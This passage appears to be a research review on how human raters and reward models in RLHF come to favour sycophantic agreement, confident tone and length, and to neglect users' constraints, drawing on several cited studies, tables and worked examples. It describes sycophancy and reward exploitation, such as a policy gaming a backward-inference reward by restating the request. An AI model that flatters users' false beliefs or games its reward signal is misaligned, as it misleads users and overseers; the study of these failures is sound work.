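Raters may also prefer a warm answer without caring whether it takes the user's side. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they did not accept the user's framing of the problem significantly more often.

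### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Existing comparisons rarely pair a well-argued falsehood with an equally detailed correction, so Sharma and colleagues built such pairs. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In every prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Each pair contained one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

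Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose wrongly, they probably shared the misconception or found the false argument convincing. They are unlikely to have chosen wrongly because they wanted to hear agreement, since they had not written the prompts and had no stake in the user being right.

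This test was deliberately hard, since few answers in ordinary training data are the highest-scoring of 4,096. But optimisation also searches for answers that score well, so a strongly optimised policy might learn to produce similar ones. Raters who judge today's answers competently could then do worse on that policy's answers.

### Errors that an overall score leaves out

Raters usually give one verdict on the whole answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated which errors affect that verdict. They gathered 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored it from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error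 lowered the score.

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' overall scores the most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, as did what the researchers call inconsistency, where the answer misstates or changes information given in the request. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

A refusal and a summary that changes the article's facts both fail the request, yet raters punished the refusal heavily and the altered summary lightly. Their choices therefore don't divide neatly into approval and request. The difference seems to be how easy the problem is to notice. Crowdworkers marking errors agreed almost perfectly on refusals, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, but only at 0.64 on factual errors.

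The low weight on factual errors may also reflect errors that the raters missed. Crowdworkers marked the errors too, and if they missed most of them, the regression would understate how much raters mind an error they do see. A follow-up experiment suggests that they missed many. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new texts, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves, about 60 for each instruction. The table gives the percentage of texts with each error, excluding refusals.

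| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd / researchers | Misstates the request: crowd / researchers | Breaks format or length rule: crowd / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 9.0 / 4.2 |
| None | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Sound assertive | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 2.0 / 0.0 |

The researchers found more factual errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. Although the crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, they reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts but at less than a tenth of it in assertive texts. The samples are small, and the researchers knew what they were testing for, but the difference is large.

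The middle column matters most here because misstating the request is a request failure, and crowdworkers overlooked it far more often when the text sounded confident. A confident tone appeals to raters and hides request failures, as in the lease example, so training on such choices could make approval-seeking and request failures more common together.

### Missed constraints and unanswered questions

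By contrast, crowdworkers reported more breaches of format and length rules than the researchers did, so there is no sign that they overlooked them. But the tasks contained few such rules, and a rater has much more to keep track of when a user sets six conditions on an answer. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how often raters overlook an unmet constraint or an unanswered part of a question.

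Raters notice when an answer misses the request entirely. Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. Raters may not notice partial misses, which they can catch only by checking the answer against the request.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed 300 crowdworkers pairs of answers from HH-RLHF with all the text blurred, so they had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. Across 1,000 pairs, each with three raters, they went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases and to the answer they eventually chose in 38%. They also tended to skip the ends of answers, especially of the ones they rejected. This is indirect evidence, but a rater who reads this way could miss that an answer never addresses the user's second question.

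Skipping text was not associated with more disagreement between raters, but raters who all skip the same ending will agree with each other and miss the same things. The experiment recorded what raters read and chose, not whether the answers met the request. Raters also had to uncover the text with a mouse, which is not how people normally read.

Raters sometimes notice a problem with an answer and choose the answer anyway. In one pair, a user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. One rater spent a long time on that phrase and still chose the second answer, which suggests that an odd answer can be chosen because it is memorable.

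Researchers who need reliable judgments about constraints have people check each constraint rather than rely on overall preference. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge instruction-following, two people independently judged every answer against every constraint, and a third made spot checks. The annotators also removed ambiguous pairs, including those in which the answer that broke a constraint was better written. This keeps the labels clean but excludes the cases in which a rater giving an overall verdict would be most tempted to choose wrongly.

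Filtering by agreement can also fail to catch omissions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of comparisons with three to five raters per pair, keeps the three verdicts that agree most. It drops the pair if even those differ widely, partly because some raters may have missed something important. But if three of five raters overlooked a missing item and preferred the smoother answer, the filter would keep their verdicts and discard those of the two who noticed it. Raters can also declare that neither answer is valid, which ordinary comparisons don't allow, but the developers leave such pairs out of reward-model training.

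An easier remedy may be to change what raters pay attention to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge it by whichever quality stands out, and that time pressure encourages them to rely on surface features. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had first checked a text for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Asking raters whether each answer meets each constraint before asking which answer they prefer should therefore make their choices reflect more of the failures to follow the request.

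### Two reasons to favour agreement

Raters may favour agreement with a user's false belief because it is kinder, or because they share the belief and are trying to reward accuracy. Access to reference material should help raters who share the belief, but not those who knowingly choose the kinder answer over the correct one. Those raters need different instructions, such as to put correctness before tone.

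Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models and policies will be more sycophantic if the people rating the answers also wrote the prompts. Someone who writes a false belief into a prompt usually holds it, whereas an independent rater may not.

In an invented example, raters who share the mistake choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. If one independent rater in five shares the mistake, the agreeing answer is chosen in 44% of comparisons, and the reward gap is −0.24. If the prompts' authors do the rating and all share the mistake, it is chosen in 80%, and the gap is +1.39. With the same prompts and answers, training would reduce sycophancy in the first case and increase it in the second.

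The Meta figures partly fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena voters, who rate answers to their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for validating invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including their users, models and topics. Asking raters to use their own opinion as the standard is evidently not enough to produce a large gap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment team told raters to follow their individual opinion instead of an outside rubric, yet that dataset has the smallest gap. Its many ties suggest that the answers seldom differed in how agreeable they were.

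People rating their own conversations also seem to care more about their values than they expect to. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers to prompts they had written. Beforehand, participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average, and of answers that reflected their values at 54. When they later explained their choices, the averages were 79 and 67. Part of the shift may come from the set-up, because most of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, and participants could mark a reason as not applicable.

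A proper test would ask both the prompt's author and a stranger what they believe, then randomly assign the same pairs of answers to one or the other to choose between. Recording beliefs is essential because a supportive answer also flatters the author. If authors chose agreement more often, that alone would not show whether they were defending a belief or enjoying the support.

Independent raters might reward sycophancy less than people rating answers to their own prompts, but they might also miss more answers that fail to do what the user had in mind, because they have to guess what the user meant. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This suggests that people's ratings reflect at least some of their own wishes.

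### From comparisons to a trained policy

None of these studies shows what a policy trained on the comparisons would do. Sharma and colleagues could adjust only for the features GPT-4 had labelled, so an unlabelled feature correlated with agreement may have driven the choices. The comparisons also cover only answers written by particular models. A policy in training soon writes different answers, which the reward model has to score even though no rater has compared them.

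Even raters who prefer corrections to false agreement could produce a sycophantic policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices may still learn that agreement in general earns reward. Suppose 90% of users' claims are true, and agreeing answers win 65% of comparisons on true claims and 40% on false ones. Agreement then wins 62.5% of comparisons overall, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones would give agreement a reward advantage of 0.51 on every claim, including the false ones, where raters preferred corrections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the data to test this.

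Optimising against a reward model can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling with the reward model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on the same HH-RLHF comparisons. Stronger selection made responses less likely to repeat users' wrong answers and mistaken attributions, even though matching the user's beliefs had been one of the best predictors of raters' choices.

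## Whether reward models take account of the request

Raters see the prompt next to the answers, and they mark down an answer that misses the request entirely. But their judgment reaches the policy only through the reward model, which has to learn from the raters' comparisons to take the prompt into account. Ordinary training does surprisingly little to encourage this.

### How the prompt can drop out

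Suppose a user asks for an introduction to the Eiffel Tower, and raters prefer two polished paragraphs to the answer "330 metres." A reward model could learn from this comparison either that the paragraphs give the introduction the user wanted or that polished paragraphs are better than fragments. These lessons favour different answers only when another user asks for only the tower's height, and the dataset is unlikely to contain the same two answers under that prompt.

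In most preference data, each pair of answers appears under only one prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever causes the difference. To learn that the prompt matters, the reward model needs examples in which the same kind of answer is preferred under one prompt and rejected under another.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether a reward model's preferences depend on the prompt. Using a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, they calculated the reward gap (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) for pairs of answers from two of the model's training datasets. Then they replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset and calculated the gap again. The gaps stayed centred around their original values.

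Suppose A leads B by 2.0 under the original prompt, and by 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.0 under four unrelated ones, an average of 1.8. The reward model's predicted probability that raters choose A is then 88% with the right prompt and about 86% with the wrong one. The penalty for the pair is 0.13 with the right prompt and about 0.15 without it, so making more use of the prompt would barely reduce the penalty.

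If the request is instead "How tall is the Eiffel Tower? Just the figure, please.", B is the better answer. But if the reward model still scores A 1.8 higher, training at pressure 1 multiplies the odds of the long answer by 6. A base policy that answered this request with two paragraphs 10% of the time would do so 40% of the time after training.

### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. The prompt-free part is one number for each pair of answers, the same under every prompt. The prompt-related part is whatever remains under a particular prompt. They define the prompt-free part, F, by the condition

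average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − F) = 1/2

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of z. In words, F is the amount that has to come off A's lead before the reward model, averaged over prompts, has no favourite. A computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Over the four unrelated prompts in the example F is 1.8, which leaves a prompt-related part of 0.2 under the original prompt.

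Averaging each answer's score over prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate the result. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one answer scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while the other scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. The first answer has a much higher average but scores lower on 99.9% of prompts.

The split between the prompt-free and prompt-related parts depends on the weight chosen for the original prompt in the average. If it gets all the weight, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues also assume that the reward is the sum of the two parts. They acknowledge that this may not suit every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a reward on its own.

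More fundamentally, the swap test does not prove that a reward model ignores prompts. A reward model could add a score for good writing to a large bonus for being on topic. Both answers would get the bonus under the original prompt and neither would under a random one, so the gap between their scores would stay the same. Yet this model would always score an on-topic answer above an off-topic one. An unchanged gap shows only that the difference in score between these two answers doesn't depend on the prompt, and sometimes it shouldn't, for instance if one answer is incoherent.

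A second experiment by Mao and colleagues is more convincing because it uses prompts that ought to reverse the choice. They took comparisons from a public dataset, copied half of them, and swapped the winner and loser in each copy. They also added an instruction to each copied prompt, asking for an answer as short as possible where the longer answer had originally won, and as long as possible otherwise. A reward model that took account of the instruction could learn both the originals and the copies without conflict. With ordinary training, a model with 1 billion parameters came to favour the originally rejected answers in general, because length alone was enough to predict the winner in the copies. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original comparisons alone. So, at least in a very small model,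 ordinary training failed to teach the model to use the prompt even when the data made the prompt decisive.

### Training on the pairs that need the prompt

Their remedy changes which comparisons the reward model learns from at each step. Training uses the pairs whose prompt-free gap is small or favours the wrong answer, and saves the rest for later. When the gap is large and favours the right answer, the reward model can pick the winner without the prompt, so more training on that pair mostly strengthens its habit of ignoring the prompt.

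On the data with reversed copies, the method brought the RewardBench average back to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from clean data. On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, it raised the average from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. A rival method that adds artificially constructed pairs reached 77% and 70% respectively. The better reward models also selected better answers, raising the length-corrected win rate with best-of-32 on AlpacaEval 2, a test on general requests, from 35.8% to 44.7%.

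These gains are large for a change in the order of training, which suggests that scoring answers without regard to the prompt had been hurting performance significantly. But RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 measure general quality, so some of the improvement may come from a weaker preference for long answers rather than closer attention to what the user asked.

### Maths solutions without the question

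Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the reward model's input. They used maths problems and reward models that score a solution by how likely it is to be correct. A solver model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and the researchers counted how often the pick was right across four benchmarks. The table gives results for a strong solver with 7 billion parameters and a weak one with 1 billion, each paired with a different reward model.

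| What the reward model received | Strong solver, best-of-16 | Weak solver, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| The question and the solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| The solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| The solution and another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Selection by the reward model improved the strong solver's results by 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 points without it. The effect is clearer for the weak solver, which gained 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. In both cases, most of the gain remained when the question was removed. When the reward model had only four solutions to choose from, however, removing the question halved the strong solver's gain.

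Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem. Their other tests only partly support this. When they supplied the wrong question, the weak solver did slightly worse than with no selection at all. Randomly changing the numbers in the question moved the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on simple word problems. If the scores did not depend on the question, they would have been the same in every case. The models evidently compare the solution with the question when one is supplied, though they still perform fairly well without it.

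Reward models can judge a worked solution without seeing the question because the solution usually reveals it. A solution that begins "Sam has 12 apples and gives away 5" leaves little doubt about what was asked. Nearly all the solutions to a problem will also be attempts at the right problem, so the main thing left to judge is the working. Responses to other requests can reveal less. Nobody could tell from a 60-word summary that the user had set a 40-word limit.

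These reward models also learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not from raters' preferences. The result shows that a reward model can do well on a common kind of task while making little use of the request, but not how much a reward model trained on human preferences would use it.

### Off-topic answers and broken constraints

A more direct test gives a reward model two answers, only one of which does what the user asked. The test requires people to agree on which one. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 such pairs. Some are adversarial, meaning the researchers kept pairs that had misled ChatGPT. Two experts judged which answer better followed the instruction in 80 of the pairs, and they agreed on 94%. People agreed 63% of the time on MT-Bench, an earlier collection of general preferences.

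The experts were researchers on the project, though not the ones who wrote the pairs, and they answered a narrower question than raters usually get. Still, agreement was high enough that if a reward model does badly on pairs like these, its developers can't blame differences in taste.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests attention to the request at two levels. In both, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. In the Focus part, which follows LLMBar's approach, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and answers to the rewritten versions become the wrong answers. For example, one user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers cover its environmental effects, its influence on international relations and American public opinion. The Precise Instruction Following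 part adds a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks which answers comply.

| Model | Kind | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 90.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | General model as judge | 86.2% | 41.9% |
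| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model as judge | 80.5% | 61.9% |

These scores date from 2025. Among the models that Malik and colleagues list as the top performers, the best score on constraints was 66.3%. The constraints part has only 160 prompts, so a score near 40% could be off by about 8 points either way, but the gap between the columns is much too large to be due to chance.

The second row also helps to interpret the swap test. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is a larger model from the same series as the one whose reward gaps hardly changed with random prompts. If the smaller model resembles it, both results can be true, because the reward model uses the prompt to recognise an off-topic answer but not to choose between two on-topic answers. Most ordinary comparisons are between two on-topic answers.

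The choice of training comparisons affects a reward model's score on Focus much more than its score on constraints. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point on two datasets. The models scored 71.3% and 93.7% on Focus, but 35.6% and 37.5% on constraints. A larger model didn't do better on constraints either. Trained on both datasets combined, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 44.4% at 8 billion parameters and 41.9% at 70 billion.

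### Why the competing answers come from one model

For the constraint prompts, Malik and colleagues drew all four answers from a single language model. If the answers came from different models, one that broke the constraint might be much better written than the one that met it. A reward model that chose the better-written answer would not clearly be wrong, since nobody has settled how much quality a user would give up for an emoji at the end of every sentence. Using one model keeps quality roughly equal, so the answers differ mainly in whether they meet the constraint. For the same reason, the researchers removed constraints that tended to ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

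Comparing answers of equal quality makes the test fair, but also easier than training, where style and quality vary as well as compliance. A reward model that detects a broken constraint may still give the smoother answer a higher score. A score of 40% under equal quality therefore probably overstates how well a reward model would enforce constraints when the answer that breaks them has a more attractive style.

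### One broken constraint among several

Real requests often combine several conditions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built 444 pairs of answers to instructions with multiple constraints, such as length, format, keywords and style. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. In each pair, one answer met every constraint and the other broke at least one, so guessing which was better would be right 50% of the time.

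| Constraints broken by the worse answer | Pairs | Six reward models | Reward model plus checking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 47 | 72–87% | 78.7% |
| Two | 133 | 62–69% | 69.2% |
| One | 264 | 54–60% | 78.0% |

The reward models usually distinguished careful answers from careless ones, but their accuracy was little better than chance when the two answers differed by a single constraint. This is worrying for training because an improved policy will mostly produce answers that miss only one of several conditions, which the reward model can barely detect.

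The last column shows a system that adds automatic checks to one of the six reward models. A language model, GPT-4o mini, picks out the constraints that a program could test, writes a short program for each and runs it on the answer. The system adds the result to the reward model's score, along with a check on facts where one is needed. On pairs that differ by one constraint, the full system scored 78.0%, compared with 59.5% for the reward model alone and 51.9% for GPT-4o mini alone as a judge. When Peng and colleagues removed the constraint checker, the system's accuracy over all the pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

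So GPT-4o mini could turn many of these constraints into working tests, even though it could hardly tell which answer was better when asked directly. The request was clear enough, but the model failed when it had to reduce everything to one overall judgment.

Newer results point the same way. The 842 instructions in *IF-RewardBench* average more than five constraints each, and a judge has to rank several answers from one model instead of picking a winner. Rankings are scored by Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. People scored 0.755 (about 88% of pairs in the right order), and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested in March 2026, scored 0.609 (about 80%). No dedicated reward model scored above 0.2 (about 60%).

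People also find it hard to spot broken constraints. On a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 at identifying constraints that an answer met and 0.74 at identifying ones it broke, even though they judged one constraint at a time. Some of the weakness in reward models may therefore come from the ratings. But a reward model scored 0.2, far below the 0.755 that people scored, so rater error is unlikely to explain all of it.

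### Guessing the request from the answer

One way to make a reward model use the prompt more is to score each answer by how well the prompt can be inferred from it. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, give a language model only the answer and have it guess the instruction that most plausibly produced that answer. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. If the user asks which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is about pandas, the guess will mention China and the overlap will fall.

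Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2 with 13 small models, none above 8 billion parameters. On Focus, the method averaged 59.6%, while the best of three ways of asking the same models to judge the answers directly averaged 27.3%, barely above chance. On Precise Instruction Following, the method averaged 23.3%, slightly below chance. One would expect this difference, because an answer about bomb tests in the Pacific is evidence of a different question, but the letter u in an answer is no evidence that the user had banned it.

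The method nevertheless improved instruction following when Wang and colleagues used it as the reward in training. On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 75.4% to 81.3%, compared with 78.0% when the same small model judged answers directly. When a larger model did the guessing, the advantage over direct judging shrank to 0.4 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Perhaps answers that stay close to the request also tend to include the keywords and sections that IFEval requires.

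A policy could also exploit this reward by repeating the request in its answer. Wang and colleagues reply that such answers are rare and easy to detect. They add that inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into wrong answers harmed their method less than it harmed direct judging. But strong optimisation can make rare answers common if they score highly. The method also fails on harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal.

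Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a similar idea to correct an ordinary reward model. They trained a decoder, a small network, to reconstruct a numerical summary of a prompt from a numerical summary of an answer. For each of 20,000 prompts, they used four answers from different sources. These answers respond to the same request in different styles, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common. The reconstruction error measures how far an answer has strayed from its prompt.

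When Lu and colleagues had a model rewrite good answers to be longer or more sycophantic, the decoder favoured the original 87.7% of the time. When used to separate answers that had won comparisons from those that had lost, it scored 48.7%, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder measures something independent of raters' preferences.

It also supports the explanation of how reward models come to neglect the prompt. Across 70,000 comparisons used to train the reward model, the preferred responses had only slightly lower reconstruction errors than the rejected ones. If preferred and rejected responses barely differ in how close they are to the prompt, training on them will barely teach a reward model to value that closeness.

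Adding the error to the training objective in effect subtracts a multiple of it from the final reward. In a 9-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. Lu and colleagues also wrote two long versions of each answer, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the corrected model preferred it 64.2% of the time. The ordinary model's score is much lower than the scores above 90% on Focus, probably because the drift was subtle. The correction slightly lowered accuracy on safety questions, where a good refusal looks off topic, and it can reward an answer that is relevant but false.

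Both repairs help a reward model identify what an answer is about, but neither lets it reliably detect a broken word limit, which was the reward models' weakest area.

### A separate fault, or an opening for style?

Insensitivity to the prompt could arise even if every rater read carefully and judged perfectly, because it comes from how comparisons pair answers with prompts. In that sense it is separate from approval failure, which requires raters to prefer the wrong thing. On its own, this insensitivity does limited harm. A reward model that can't detect whether an answer meets a word limit gives no advantage to breaking it, so the rate of broken limits stays the same as in the base policy.

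Problems arise when the answers that miss the request also have a quality raters like. Suppose meeting the limit is worth 1.0 to raters, and a confident style is worth either nothing or 0.5. Half of the base policy's answers are plain and meet the limit, and half are confident and break it. The table shows how many break it after training at pressure 4, when the reward model learns either the full value of meeting the limit or only a fifth of it.

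| | Style worth nothing | Style worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model gives 1.0 for meeting the limit | 2% | 12% |
| Reward model gives 0.2 for meeting the limit | 31% | 77% |

Training leaves a few more misses when raters favour confidence and many more when the reward model undervalues the limit, but in both cases misses still fall from 50%. They rise only when the two conditions are combined. Even then, the raters themselves would have preferred the plain answer 62% of the time, so their taste for confidence contributes to the rise but does not explain it alone.

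How close real systems come to the bottom right of the table depends on the kind of request. The best reward models that Malik and colleagues tested nearly always rejected answers to a different question, so style alone is unlikely to make them prefer an answer that is plainly off topic. But reward models detected a single broken constraint only slightly better than chance, and Hosking and colleagues found that texts written to sound assertive misstated the request more often than cautious ones did. For constraints, then, insensitivity to the prompt seems to be more a condition that allows a pleasing style to be rewarded than an alternative to approval failure.

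If the reward model has lost information that the raters supplied, a developer should fix the reward model, because more careful raters will help only a little. A developer could test for this directly by training two policies on the same comparisons, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model trained to use the prompt, and counting the constraints each policy breaks. If the second policy broke far fewer, the raters had already supplied the right signal.

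## Whether reward models favour agreement, confidence and length

A reward model that took full account of the prompt could still reward a wrong answer for agreeing with the user, because the prompt often contains the user's opinion. This sycophancy differs from a bias towards long or confident answers. A reward model can favour length or confidence while ignoring the prompt, but it needs the prompt to determine whether an answer agrees with the user.

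*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five public reward models favour agreement, confidence and length. Four of the models are recent and do well on RewardBench 2, including Skywork Llama 8B, which scored 66.3% on that benchmark's constraints. The fifth, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Most of the tests used questions with one correct answer, so the researchers did not need raters to decide which answer was better.

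### When the user suggests a wrong answer

The researchers had each reward model score the possible answers to questions from four datasets, and kept the questions where the correct answer scored highest. They then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is..."), and had the model rescore the answers. The table shows how often the model now favoured the user's wrong answer.

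| Reward model | School maths | Academic subjects | General knowledge | Mixed reasoning | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25% | 22% | 20% | 37% | 24% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 24% | 12% | 31% | 31% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 60% | 35% | 34% | 55% | 43% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 76% | 50% | 27% | 55% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 87% | 55% | 58% | 69% | 63% |

Only the prompt changed between the two rounds, so a reward model that ignored prompts would have a rate of 0% in every column. In the prompt-swapping tests, changing the whole prompt hardly moved the reward gaps, but here a single sentence reversed the ranking on between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the questions. The overall rates are broadly in line with those of Shapira and colleagues, who found that agreement outscored correction on 30 to 40% of prompts.

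Some of the switching may not be a fault. A reward model that picked at random among four options would be right on a quarter of the questions, and there is little wrong with dropping a lucky guess when the user disagrees. This matters most for DeBERTa, which favoured the user's answer about as often when that answer was right (60%) as when it was wrong (63%). Scores can also be unstable. Skywork Llama 8B moved away from the correct answer on 11% of questions even when the user had suggested that answer.

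The AllenAI model is the clearest case of deference. It almost never changed a correct answer that the user supported, but it switched answers on 58% of questions when the user proposed a wrong one.

### When the user is right

Fein and colleagues also retested reward models on questions they had got wrong, this time with the user suggesting the correct answer. The AllenAI model switched to it 70 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, and Skywork Llama 8B switched 27 to 50% of the time. The AllenAI model's deference therefore also made it the most likely to accept a correction.

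Whether deference helps overall depends on how often users are right. On the mixed reasoning questions, when Skywork Qwen 8B had been right and the user was wrong, it switched to the user's answer 36.5% of the time. When it had been wrong and the user was right, it switched 57% of the time. Suppose it starts out right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and users' mistakes are unrelated to its own. If users are right half the time, deference makes 146 correct rankings wrong and corrects 57 wrong ones. If users are right 80% of the time, it makes 58 wrong and corrects 91.

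A sensible reward model would therefore give more weight to users who are likely to know the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varies how reliable the user seems, which Fein and colleagues did not do, but it tests language models that answer questions themselves. These models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. This suggests that some sycophancy comes from models usefully learning from the prompt but giving too much weight to what the user thinks, though reward models may not work the same way.

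### Hedged answers

A correct answer should score lower if it is hedged, because a plain statement is more useful than the same statement with a doubt attached. But a hedged correct answer should score higher than a confident wrong one, and a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. On the maths questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the unhedged one, choosing the hedged answer between 1% and 39% of the time depending on the model and dataset.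 The only exception was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged answer 63% of the time on general knowledge.

The bias towards confidence probably starts with raters. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts, and Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty. If so, it is clearly an approval failure and doesn't depend on the request. A policy could raise its score by dropping its hedges without getting more answers right.

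### Long answers

To test whether reward models favour length, the researchers used school maths problems with worked solutions. Each problem had a wrong solution and a correct one, both about 180 words long, plus a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rate the correct solution, padded or not, above the wrong one equally often.

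| Reward model | Chooses the short correct solution | Chooses the long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not tell right solutions from wrong ones when they were equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length. The four newer models prefer shorter answers. Their developers chose training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. If so, the newer bias comes from an attempt to fix the earlier one, and only indirectly from raters' tastes.

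Although the newer models penalise length in some cases, their scores tended to rise with length on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, some of which call for longer answers.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tried to repair these biases without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for long answers, did the same for short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations that tracks length. They then removed whatever part of each new answer's activations lay along it:

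h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the list of activations, p is the direction, scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far h extends along p.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, one tracking correctness and the other length, and the score is the first plus half the second. A long correct answer with activations (2, 3) scores 3.5, and a short correct answer with (2, 1) scores 2.5. The repair sets the length activation to zero, so both score 2. In a real model the direction usually involves many activations, but the calculation is the same.

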